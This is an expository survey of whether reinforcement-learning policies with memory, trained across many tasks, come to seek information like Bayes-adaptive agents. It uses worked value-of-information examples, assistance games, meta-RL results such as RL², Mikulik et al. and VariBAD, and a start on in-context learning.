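# Whether policies trained by policy gradients become implicit Bayesian information seekers

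## Background: hidden goals, the value of a question, and policies with memory

An assistant that receives an incomplete request can ask the user for the missing details or guess them. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Book a flight to London", which leaves out the budget, the departure time and the user's tolerance for layovers. An assistant that guesses may book the wrong ticket, but asking takes up the user's time, and too many questions are annoying. In the standard account from decision theory, the assistant assigns probabilities to what the user might want, works out how an answer would change them, and asks if the expected improvement in its choice outweighs the trouble of asking.

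A system might also learn to behave this way through training, without anyone programming the calculation. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions based on what it has seen) to increase them. If training covers many tasks or users whose details the agent cannot see, finding out which one it faces raises its reward. A policy with memory may then learn to give up reward for information when, and only when, it can expect the information to bring in more reward later, as an ideal Bayesian agent would. Such a policy would be implicitly Bayesian. To judge whether training produces one, we need an exact description of the ideal.

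### Acting on a belief

The usual model of acting without full knowledge is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has states s, actions a, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), a reward R(s, a), and observation probabilities Z(o | s′). The agent sees only the observation o, not the state. If it could see the state, the model would be an ordinary Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

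Since the state is hidden, the agent has to work from its history of actions and observations. The belief b condenses that history into a posterior probability for each state. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / η

where η is the probability of observing o, which makes the new probabilities sum to one. The sum predicts where the state has moved, and the factor Z then favours the states that best explain what the agent saw. *Adaptive Belief Discretization for POMDP Planning* (2021) gives the two steps under their common name, the Bayes filter. Once the agent has its belief it can forget the rest, since two histories that lead to the same belief call for the same action.

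In many problems the hidden part never changes while the agent is at work: it is the identity of the task, or what the user wants. Call it θ. The Bayes-adaptive decision process handles this case by making the belief over θ part of the state. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) refers readers for the formulation to Martin's work of 1967 and to Duff (2002), whose dissertation *Optimal learning* concerns ways of computing solutions. The trick is that the agent always knows its own belief. The pair (s, b) is therefore fully visible, and a problem with a hidden parameter turns into an ordinary decision process over a much larger set of states. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives its Bellman equation, which defines the best achievable value of each pair, as

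V*(s, b) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, b, a) V*(s′, b′) ]

Here γ is the discount factor for later rewards, P(s′ | s, b, a) is the transition probability averaged over the belief b, and b′ is the belief after a Bayesian update on the move to s′. When the reward also depends on θ, as it does if a user's wishes are hidden, the reward's average under b replaces R(s, a), and the update uses what the user says or does as well as s′.

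The b′ on the right-hand side makes information valuable. An action may earn no reward now and still be the best one, because it leads to a belief from which later actions earn more. The equation contains no bonus for curiosity. Behaviour that satisfies it is Bayes-adaptive, and is optimal only relative to the agent's starting prior. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) includes this qualification in its definition.

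The equation is much easier to write down than to solve. Duff and Barto call the general problem intractable in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, though relatively efficient methods exist for bandits (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs). Much of the interest in training a policy comes from this difficulty, because if training could produce the solution, nobody would have to solve the equation directly.

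### Ask or guess: a worked example

A user wants A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The assistant gets a reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. It may ask one question, which reduces its reward by c, and the answer is correct 90% of the time.

Guessing A earns 0.70 on average. If the assistant asks, it hears "A" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and Bayes' rule raises its belief in A to 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95. It hears "B" with probability 0.34, and its belief in B becomes 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. In both cases it should follow the answer, which is right with probability 0.9, so asking earns 0.90 − c on average. This is better than guessing when c is below 0.20.

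That 0.20 is the value of information. Dong and colleagues write it as the difference between two values:

VoI(q) = Σ over answers y of p(y | q, b) · V(b after y) − V(b)

where V(b) is the expected payoff of the best action under belief b. Their assistant subtracts the cost, asks the question with the highest positive remainder, and acts when no question has one. The terminology varies a little. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, give the name to the whole expected value after the answer, before subtracting V(b). The decision comes out the same, since they then compare it with the value of acting at once.

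Now suppose the user wants A with probability 0.95. Guessing A earns 0.95. An answer of "A" raises the assistant's belief in A, and an answer of "B" lowers it to 0.095/0.14, or about 0.68. The assistant chooses A either way, so the question has no value, even if asking carries no penalty. In this example, a single question has value only when the assistant is less than 90% sure of its guess, because the answer is 90% reliable.

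Expected information gain instead measures how much the same question reduces the entropy of the belief on average. Entropy is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

| Prior probability of the likelier goal | Payoff of guessing | Payoff after one answer, before cost | Value of information | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.53 bits |
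| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.46 bits |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.12 bits |

At a prior of 0.95, the answer still removes about 40% of the uncertainty on average, so an assistant that asks until it is certain enough would keep asking. Higher stakes widen the gap between the value of information and the information gain. If the reward for the right action were 10 instead of 1, the value at a prior of 0.70 would rise to 2, while the gain would stay at 0.46 bits. Dong and colleagues built this contrast into a test, with a reward of 1 for guessing an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease.

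Information gain remains popular because it needs no estimate of what each action is worth. *CLAIM* (2026), a recent method for training language models to clarify requests, simulates an answer to each candidate question, measures how much the spread of the models' own replies narrows, and keeps the question that narrows it most. Restricting the belief to things that matter to the task rules out idle questions about the user's birthday, but it does not help in the case of the 0.95 prior, where the question is relevant and still cannot change the action. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had assistants answer ambiguous questions from simulated users, and compared their value-of-information method with a variant that maximised information gain and a rule that asked until entropy had fallen far enough. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model and the assistant's answer ending the conversation, the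 two alternatives came close in correctness but asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions.

A value-of-information calculation that looks only one question ahead can undervalue asking when the assistant may ask twice. Keep the prior at 0.95 and suppose that each answer errs independently. A single question is still worthless. But the assistant could plan to ask again if it hears "B", and to switch to B only if it hears "B" both times. It then acts correctly with probability 0.855 + 0.0855 + 0.0405 = 0.981. The plan needs 1.14 questions on average, so it beats guessing if the penalty per question is less than about 0.027. An assistant that looked only one question ahead would never ask the first question. The Bellman equation accounts for the two-question plan because the value of the next belief includes the option of asking again. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their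 one-step estimate has this limitation.

Holding a belief does not by itself make an agent ask, either. A common shortcut, posterior sampling, draws one hypothesis at random from the belief and acts as if it were true. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with the Bayes-adaptive policy, which takes into account how the belief will change. In the example, an assistant using posterior sampling acts as if it already knows whether the user wants A or B, so it never asks if asking reduces its reward at all. With a prior of 0.7 on A, it earns 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 on average, less than the 0.7 it would earn by always guessing A.

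### Assistance games

The user in the example only answers questions. People also act for themselves, drop hints and correct mistakes. An assistance game covers all of these behaviors. In it, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, which only the person knows at the start. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an early version, the hidden-goal Markov decision process. The user begins each episode with a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and the assistant sees everything the user does but not the goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the person a full player who also chooses actions. The game has states, a set of actions for each player, transition probabilities that depend on both players' actions, a discount factor,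 a set of possible reward parameters θ, and a prior over starting states and parameters. Only the person observes θ, but both players receive the same reward.

With two players who each reason about the other, this is a hard kind of problem. It becomes a familiar one if we fix a model of the person, meaning a probability πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) for each thing the person might do in state s given the goal θ. Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the best assistant for such a person is equivalent to solving a POMDP with a single agent, and Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, build on that result. The reduction goes as follows. The hidden state is the pair of s and θ. Whenever the assistant acts, the environment draws the person's action from πᴴ, so the person becomes part of the transition probabilities. The assistant observes what the person did and updates its belief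 over goals:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ)

A person's action is evidence for the goals under which they were likely to take it. Fern and colleagues describe the same structure by giving each goal its own decision process. The assistant is in one of these processes without knowing which, so a user with a hidden goal is formally a task with hidden details.

The game has no separate reward for asking questions. In the conversational version that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define, the reward is the value of the final outcome minus the burden on the user of reading, answering and putting up with wrong actions, so a question by itself only lowers the reward. Asking can still be optimal because the assistant maximises the return over the whole episode, and the action it takes after the answer earns more on average than the one it would have taken before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out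 that the shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, without a separate objective for either. This depends on the episode continuing after the question. If it ended with the assistant's first message, guessing would be better, because a guess would earn 0.70 and a question would earn −c.

Corrections also change the calculation. Suppose the user can correct a wrong action, with a penalty of k, where k is less than 1. Guessing A then earns 1 − 0.3k, and asking first earns 1 − 0.1k − c, so asking is now better only if c is less than 0.2k. When k is small, trying an action may be a more efficient way to find out what the user wants than asking.

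A robot that uses a fixed model of the person can do worse, because people adapt to whoever is helping them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose paperclips are worth 0.51 each and staples 0.49. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips. A robot that starts with no idea of the values and assumes the person is working efficiently as usual would infer a strong preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person had instead made one of each, giving up 0.02, the robot would have inferred that the two kinds were equally valuable and made 50 of each, worth 50 in total. A person who understands the robot will therefore act partly to inform it, which a model fitted to people working alone leaves out.

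*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how badly this can turn out in a block-building task. One move is the only good one for the structure the person wants, and one of two equally good moves for another structure. A robot that models the person as working alone therefore considers the move twice as likely under the true goal as under the other. If the robot initially gave the true goal a probability below one third, the move cannot raise that probability above one half, and the robot completes the wrong structure whatever the person does.

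One response is to treat the person's habits and limitations as hidden too. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, show that helping a person of bounded rationality reduces to a Bayes-adaptive POMDP. This formulation is mathematically sound, but it makes an already hard problem larger. Fern and colleagues proved that even the hidden-goal version with deterministic dynamics is PSPACE-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known. They also call the cases behind the proof pathological, because the user's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Ordinary users' actions reveal more, so the worst case may be a poor guide to typical cases.

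### Policy gradients and memory

Policy gradient methods avoid the planning problem by trial and error. The policy is usually a neural network that gives each action a probability. The method runs it for a batch of episodes and then adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by higher reward than expected become more probable. In REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, each step of each episode contributes

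∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) · (Gₜ − Bₜ)

to the adjustment. Here hₜ is the history so far, Gₜ is the sum of rewards from step t onwards, and Bₜ is a baseline, an estimate of what that sum would normally be. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to move the weights to make aₜ more probable, and the bracket determines how far to move and whether to go forwards or backwards. PPO adds a limit on how much one update can change the policy. GRPO, widely used with language models, takes its baseline from other attempts at the same prompt. IMPALA collects experience on many machines at once and corrects for the delay this causes. None of these formulas contains a belief or any measure of information. A question gets credit only through Gₜ, that is, through whatever the policy managed to earn after hearing the answer.

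A policy must remember an answer to use it. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a memory-based policy as a function that takes the last action, the last observation and the previous memory state, and returns action probabilities and a new memory state. In a recurrent network, the memory is a vector of numbers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the context window holds the history itself. The weights stay fixed within a task, so all adaptation happens in memory. Meta-reinforcement learning trains such a policy on tasks drawn at random from a task distribution and clears the memory only when the task changes. De Vries and colleagues stress the timing of this reset, because one task may last for several episodes and what the agent learned in the first still holds in the second. The belief is a function of the history,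 so a large enough memory can hold whatever a Bayes-adaptive agent needs, and the task distribution serves as the prior. Under suitable conditions, the best memory-based policy for a task distribution is provably the Bayes-adaptive one.

### What "implicitly Bayesian" can mean

Ortega and colleagues write of agents that behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model. The phrase can mean three things, which differ greatly in strength. The weakest claim is that the policy gets the same average reward over the task distribution as a Bayes-adaptive agent. A stronger claim is that the policy takes the same action as that agent after the same history. The strongest is that the policy computes a belief, meaning that its memory encodes the posterior and its actions depend on that encoding.

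A policy's average return is weak evidence about which choices it makes. In the earlier example of a user with a prior of 0.7 on A, suppose that asking the question reduces the return by 0.19. The Bayesian agent asks and gets an average return of 0.71. A policy that always guesses A without asking gets 0.70, or 98.6% of the ideal, so a researcher who compared only average returns could easily mistake it for a Bayesian agent.

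An agent can also match the Bayesian agent's choices without having a belief. When asking a question reduces the reward by 0.10, the Bayesian agent asks once and follows the answer. A program with the single rule "ask once, then obey" does the same without using probabilities. Telling the two apart requires changing the problem. With a prior of 0.95, the Bayesian agent stops asking and earns 0.95, while the program still asks and earns 0.80. An agent can also compute a good belief and still choose badly, as posterior sampling does.

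Testing the claim about internal computation therefore requires examining the memory itself. Ortega and colleagues did this for a network trained to predict tosses of a coin with unknown bias. In theory, such a predictor needs only the counts of heads and tails. If every bias is equally likely at the start, then after n tosses it should give heads a probability of (heads + 1)/(n + 2). The possible pairs of counts form a lattice, in which heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same point. The trained network's memory states, projected onto two dimensions, formed a strikingly similar lattice. This is good evidence that a network can learn to keep the same statistics as a Bayesian. But the evidence comes from a prediction task, in which the network had no questions to ask and gave up nothing to get information. Ortega and colleagues add that training does not force the memory into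 its most compact form, so separate runs can produce different internal mechanisms.

Proponents of meta-reinforcement learning hold that training a policy with memory on reward alone, across enough tasks with hidden details, leads it to seek information as a Bayesian agent would. Critics of the training method reply that such a policy may well be optimal, but that policy gradients often never reach it because asking a question brings no reward until the policy has learned to use the answer. Advocates of explicit beliefs want designers to build in the posterior, or at least a separate prediction of the hidden goal, and let the system use it to plan or learn.

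## The argument that training across many tasks produces Bayes-optimal policies

Supporters of this view cite a proof and a few earlier experiments on problems small enough for researchers to calculate the ideal behaviour and compare it with the behaviour of the trained policies.

### Recurrent networks that learn within a task

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on a long series of related tasks. At every step the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses rewards only to adjust the weights, but here the reward is also an input, so the network can react to it immediately. The training program draws a task at random, lets the network attempt it for several episodes, and resets the hidden state only when it draws another task. The weights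 change slowly through TRPO, a policy gradient method and forerunner of PPO.

The training objective is the total discounted reward over all the episodes spent on one task, so reward lost to exploration in an early episode can be made up in a later one. Duan and colleagues saw this in small mazes with a hidden target. In the best training run, the network's successful searches took 52 steps on average in the first episode and 39 in the second, when its memory could hold the target's location. Sometimes the network lost this information and searched again. Results also varied greatly with the random initial weights.

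Bandit problems gave a cleaner test. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability that the player does not know, and the experimenters drew these probabilities uniformly from 0 to 1. The classic Bayesian solution, the Gittins index, assigns each arm a number that combines its estimated reward with the benefit of learning more about it. The player pulls the arm with the highest number. The table shows average total rewards over 1,000 new bandits.

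| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Posterior sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

In the shorter games, the network scored slightly higher than a player following the Gittins index. No policy can beat the true Bayesian optimum on average, but the Gittins index is exactly optimal only for endless play with discounted rewards, so a policy can do slightly better in a game of ten pulls. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network achieved only about 88% of the Gittins player's gain over random choice. Duan and colleagues then trained the same architecture by supervised learning to copy the Gittins player, and it matched that player's score. The network could therefore represent the better policy, but policy gradient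 training had not produced it.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, independently tried almost the same thing. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory, and gave it its last action and reward as inputs. Each episode was a new task and began with the memory reset. They trained the network with advantage actor-critic, a policy gradient method that learns its own baseline. On two-armed bandits with 100 pulls, it lost less reward than posterior sampling and UCB, a standard rule that favours arms the player has tried less often, but more than the Gittins index. These results average the best five of 100 hyperparameter settings, so they don't reflect typical performance. Without the reward as an input, the network performed at chance.

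Another of their experiments comes closer to asking a question, because the player can give up immediate reward for information. It has eleven arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh arm gives between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount reveals which arm gives 5. On the first pull, the eleventh arm earns 0.55 on average, which is 0.85 less than the 1.4 expected from a random choice among the others. A player who pulls it first and then pulls the best arm four times earns an average of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 over the episode. A player who tries the first ten arms one by one and stays with the 5 after finding it earns 11 on average. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then switched to the best one. Posterior sampling never pulls the eleventh arm, because it is not the best arm under any hypothesis.

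Here, policy gradient training produced a policy that gives up reward for information, without a curiosity bonus. The result is weaker evidence that the policy compares the information's value with the reward it gives up. Getting the information was worthwhile in every training episode, so a fixed rule of pulling the eleventh arm and then the arm it indicates would get just as much reward. Wang and colleagues found finer adjustment in a bandit whose payoffs changed quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. The network could infer the speed of change only from its rewards, and it behaved as if it had a higher learning rate in the fast episodes, as a Bayesian would.

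### How averaging over tasks brings in Bayes' rule

Neither group had programmed any probabilities into its network. Ortega and colleagues explain why training might nonetheless lead to Bayesian behaviour. Let θ be the hidden task, P(θ) the task distribution, hₜ the history before step t, aₜ the action, and oₜ the observation that follows, including any reward. A whole episode is τ, and its total reward is G(τ). Training tries to maximise the average

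J(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ | θ, π) G(τ)

The probability of an episode is a product over its steps:

P(τ | θ, π) = Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · P(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ, θ)

The policy sees only the history, so the factor π(aₜ | hₜ) is the same in every task and can move outside the sum over θ. This leaves

J(π) = Σ_τ G(τ) · [Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ)] · [Σ_θ P(θ) Πₜ P(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ, θ)]

The last bracket is the probability of the observations, given the actions, for someone who does not know the task. By the chain rule of probability, it equals a product over steps of

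P(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ) = Σ_θ P(θ | hₜ) P(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ, θ)

where P(θ | hₜ) is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives, starting from P(θ). The policy's own action probabilities cancel out of this posterior, since an agent that cannot see the task reveals nothing about it by choosing an action. Only the consequences of the action are evidence.

An average over many tasks has thus become the expected return in a single environment, which generates each observation from the agent's belief. The value of an action regroups in the same way:

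Q(h, a) = Σ_θ P(θ | h) Q_θ(h, a)

Here Q_θ(h, a) is the future return in task θ if the policy takes action a after history h and then follows its usual behaviour. To maximise J, a policy must choose the action with the highest posterior-weighted value at every history it can reach, and must continue optimally afterwards. This condition is the Bellman equation for the Bayes-adaptive problem, with the task distribution as the prior. The best memory-based policy is therefore Bayes-adaptive, even though the training program never computes a posterior.

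Counting episodes gives the same result. In the earlier example, 70% of users want A and answers are correct 90% of the time. Suppose training draws 1,000 users and the policy asks all of them. Of the 700 who want A, 630 answer "A", and so do 30 of the 300 who want B. Doing A after the answer "A" therefore earns the reward in 630 of 660 episodes, or about 95%, which is the posterior from Bayes' rule. Ortega and colleagues call such samples "Bayes-filtered". If the trainer had drawn equal numbers of users who want A and B, the figure would have been 90%. The choice of training tasks therefore sets the prior, and a policy that is optimal in training can do poorly elsewhere if that prior is wrong.

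For prediction the argument is even simpler. Suppose that a network predicts a sequence one symbol at a time and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. Averaged over tasks, the loss for the whole sequence is

−Σ_τ P(τ) log π(τ), with P(τ) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(τ | θ)

This equals the entropy of P plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from P, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best predictor is therefore P itself. At each step it averages the predictions of all the tasks, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

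π(xₜ | x₍<t₎) = Σ_θ P(θ | x₍<t₎) P(xₜ | x₍<t₎, θ)

The rule (heads + 1)/(n + 2) for a coin of unknown bias is one example. Over a sequence of any length, the Bayesian predictor's total loss exceeds that of a predictor that knew the task by at most −log P(θ), where P(θ) is the task's prior probability. If that probability is 1/8, the bound is three bits.

A predictor does not influence the sequences it learns from, so the same argument applies directly to sequence models that learn by prediction. A policy, however, produces its own histories, so the average after a question is informative only if the policy asks that question often enough during training. Ortega and colleagues handle this by starting with random actions and gradually favouring those with higher estimated value. The method they work through learns values, but they note that policy gradients would also work.

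The argument also depends on training with reward. Ortega and colleagues show that a network trained to imitate experts who already know the task learns posterior sampling instead. Such experts do not need to gather information, so the network never learns to. Duan and colleagues avoided this problem when they trained on the Gittins player's choices, because that player does not know the payoffs either and has to explore.

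### What the proof takes for granted

The proof describes the policy that maximises J. Whether a trained network is that policy depends on three premises.

The memory must hold everything in the history that matters for the choice, and how much that is depends on the tasks. For the coin predictor, keeping only the counts of heads and tails reduces more than a million possible sequences of 20 tosses to 21 cases. Ortega and colleagues point out that without such regularities, the number of histories the network must treat differently can grow exponentially with their length.

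The network must also be able to represent the optimal policy. Enough memory does not guarantee this, because the network has to compute the right action from what is in its memory, and for some tasks the function that does this may be very complicated.

Finally, training must find that policy. Ortega and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption", since success depends on the network, the optimiser and the shape of the loss. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), a review of the approach as a theory of the human mind, similarly holds that a trained policy approximates the Bayes-optimal one if the model is expressive enough and the optimiser can find the global optimum. Policy gradients take small steps uphill from wherever they start, which does not in general guarantee that they reach the global optimum.

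A policy can maximise J and still behave badly after histories that it never reaches. If it never makes a certain mistake, its response to that mistake has no effect on J. Similarly, a nearly optimal policy can behave badly after histories that it rarely reaches.

### A direct comparison with Bayesian agents

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 kinds of task for which they could compute the Bayesian solution. Ten were prediction tasks: three with coins, three with three-sided dice, and two each with exponential and Gaussian variables. The other four were two-armed bandits, two with payoffs of 0 or 1 and two with Gaussian payoffs. Each episode lasted 20 steps and used new hidden parameters drawn from a fixed prior. The networks were LSTMs with 32 units per layer for prediction and 256 for bandits. The prediction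 networks trained for 10 million steps on log loss. The bandit networks trained for 100 million steps with IMPALA, a policy-gradient method, so their results directly test what policy gradients can find.

For prediction, Mikulik and colleagues compared the network's probabilities with the exact Bayesian ones at every step and found them almost indistinguishable. For bandits, they compared average rewards, because there are often several optimal policies and comparing action probabilities would have been misleading. The network earned almost the same average reward as a Gittins-index player. The bandit result therefore establishes only nearly equal returns, the weakest meaning of "implicitly Bayesian", while the prediction result also covers the outputs after individual histories. The bandit benchmark is also slightly imperfect, because the Gittins index is not exactly optimal in a game of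 20 pulls.

The training was repeated ten times from different random weights. Early in training, the networks differed from one another, and improvement was uneven across the steps of an episode. Later, all ten moved towards the Bayesian solution along similar paths. This supports the premise about convergence, at least for these tasks. However, two-armed bandits are a favourable case for a policy gradient, because every pull both earns a reward and provides information, and a random policy tries both arms constantly. The network never has to discover a separate information-gathering action that increases reward only if it has already learned to use the information.

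Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal states, using the concept of simulation from computer science. Both agents are state machines: each input changes the machine's internal state and produces an output. One machine can simulate another if every state of the other can be translated into one of its own so that the same inputs lead to matching states and outputs. If each can simulate the other, they perform the same computation, even if they represent their states differently.

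An exact match is too much to expect of a neural network, so the researchers tested for an approximate one. The Bayesian agent's state needs only two to four numbers, such as the counts of wins and losses for each arm. The LSTM's state has 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandits. The researchers gave both agents the same history, reduced the LSTM's state to as many dimensions as the Bayesian agent's, and trained a small network to translate one state into the other. After training, the reduced dimensions captured at least 88% of the variation in the LSTM's state on every task. They then measured how far the translated state was from the real one, and how much the output changed when computed from the translated state.

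Translation from the LSTM to the Bayesian agent worked very well on both measures, so the Bayesian agent could simulate the trained network. In the other direction, the outputs sometimes differed noticeably, probably because the LSTM stores more than it needs, such as the order of the coin tosses as well as the counts. A translation from the Bayesian agent's state cannot recover that order, because LSTM states that differ only in the order of the tosses correspond to the same Bayesian state. The extra detail does not make the network's behaviour less Bayesian, but it does mean that the two agents are not internally identical.

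On the bandits, the states of networks with random, untrained weights could often be translated about as accurately as those of trained networks. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large random recurrent network tends to give every history its own state, so a separate network can work out the counts from that state. Untrained networks do not use this information to choose sensible actions. Reading a belief out of a network's memory is therefore poor evidence that training put it there or that the network acts on it. Comparing outputs gives better evidence, because it tests whether the Bayesian statistics are enough to reproduce what the network does.

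To test the effect of short memory, the team replaced the LSTM with networks that receive only a fixed number of recent steps. Short windows severely reduced performance. Extending the window to the whole episode restored performance almost completely in some tasks, but in others it levelled off below the LSTM's, so access to the whole history was evidently not enough.

Mikulik and colleagues had to use tasks simple enough to solve exactly. They conclude that training yields a Bayes-optimal policy when that policy is within the network's search space and training converges to it. Either condition may fail in harder problems, and they call for research into the suboptimal solutions that would result. They also expect more complex agents to be difficult to test, because researchers would need example histories that cover enough of what the agent might experience.

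### Larger task spaces

Researchers have since tried to approximate Bayesian exploration in problems too large for an exact solution. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) separates the belief from the choice of action. A recurrent encoder reads the history and outputs a probability distribution over m, a short list of numbers that represents the task. A decoder uses m to predict the states and rewards of the whole episode, including future steps, and errors in these predictions train the encoder. The policy receives the current state and the distribution over m, and learns from reward how to act on them.

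The VariBAD paper illustrates its method with a small grid in which the goal is in an unknown cell. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically. Posterior sampling picks one possible cell, takes the shortest route there, and picks another if the goal is elsewhere, so it keeps crossing cells it has already searched. With 15 steps per episode, the Bayes-optimal agent performs from the second episode onwards as well as an agent that knows where the goal is. Posterior sampling needs six episodes to reach that level. Averaged over 20 training runs, VariBAD reached it from the third episode, and its search paths resembled those of the Bayes-optimal agent.

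This is good evidence that a policy can learn from reward how to use a belief, but it doesn't show that reward alone would have produced the belief. In most of their experiments, Zintgraf and colleagues did not use the reward signal to train the encoder, because prediction was sufficient and training ran faster that way. VariBAD thus has more built-in structure than the networks of Duan and Wang.

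RL² has done less well as tasks have become more complex. In their survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) note that the evidence of Bayes-optimality comes from task distributions that researchers constructed by hand so that they could compute the optimum. They report that on simulated walking and running, and on the robot-arm tasks of the Meta-World benchmark, RL² often improves a little at first and then hardly at all. They suspect that one recurrent network struggles to cover the strategies that very different tasks require. On one running task with a hidden target speed, however, they report that RL² matched VariBAD and did much better than MAML, a method that adapts to each new task by further gradient steps.

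A low score on such benchmarks does not by itself show that a policy fails to seek information, because a simulated robot may identify its task quickly and still move badly. Nobody can compute the optimum on these benchmarks, so VariBAD's stronger results do not show that it explores optimally there. Hoppmann and Scholz report that VariBAD's success rate on one Meta-World task varies between 50% and 80%, and that its near-optimal exploration has been demonstrated only on simple task distributions.

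*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind, 2023) describes the largest attempt, an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent). AdA sees a simulated 3D world through a first-person camera and receives a reward only while its goal is satisfied. There are more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Many have hidden rules, such as one that replaces a yellow sphere and a black cube with a new object when they come close together. During training, AdA gets between one and six attempts at a task, and it keeps its memory when the world resets after each attempt.

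On tasks it had never seen, AdA tried combinations of objects, found ones that worked, and improved its solution in later attempts, within minutes and without any change to its weights. The team calls this "hypothesis-driven exploration" and found that AdA adapted about as quickly as trained human players. No Bayes-optimal score exists for such a world, so the comparison with people shows that AdA explores effectively but doesn't show that it values information correctly.

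Hoppmann and Scholz describe AdA as a version of VariBAD with a transformer, which would make it an example of a built-in belief. The DeepMind team instead places AdA in the same "black-box" family as the 2016 networks, in which a memory feeds the policy and there is no separate posterior over tasks. On that account, AdA is the most impressive evidence that information-seeking behaviour can emerge in a memory-based policy at scale. But its training algorithm, Muesli, combines a policy gradient with a learned model that predicts rewards, values and actions a few steps ahead, so AdA is not a pure test of policy gradients.

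AdA's success also depended on its architecture and on a teacher. Plain recurrent networks failed to adapt in this world, so the team had to use architectures that can attend to stored experience. For the first four billion training steps, a smaller teacher network guided AdA's choices. Hoppmann and Scholz report that without a teacher, a large network did worse than one less than a tenth its size, but with a teacher the large network was clearly the best. A lack of capacity cannot explain the large network's poor result without a teacher, so the difficulty lay in training.

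Most tasks drawn at random would have been too easy or too hard for AdA to learn from, so the team used a curriculum that kept selecting tasks at the edge of AdA's current abilities. This strongly improved learning but complicates the Bayesian interpretation. In the proof, the prior is the distribution of tasks that the policy trains on. A curriculum continually changes that distribution and favours tasks on which the agent can still improve, so even a perfectly trained policy would be optimal for the curriculum's mixture of tasks, not for the original 10⁴⁰ tasks.

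## The parallel case from in-context learning

Like the reward-trained agents described so far, language models can pick up a new task from their context while their weights stay fixed, though they first learn from prediction. This in-context learning is a second case in which training on many sources leads to something like Bayesian inference. It also separates two abilities that reward-trained agents acquire together: working out the hidden task from evidence, and choosing which evidence to get.

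### Inferring the source of a text

Suppose a corpus contains court judgments and chess commentaries. After "the defence", a judgment may continue with "argued" and a commentary with "collapsed on the queenside". A model predicts the next word better if it uses the earlier words to infer the kind of document. The formula for the best predictor is the same as before. It averages the predictions of all the sources, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

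Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used this idea to explain a puzzling ability of GPT-3. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the model gives the highest probability to "Polish", although nobody trained it to learn from lists of examples. In their theory, each training document is generated by first drawing a concept θ at random. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which moves between unseen states and emits a word from each. A biography, for example, tends to move from name to nationality to occupation.

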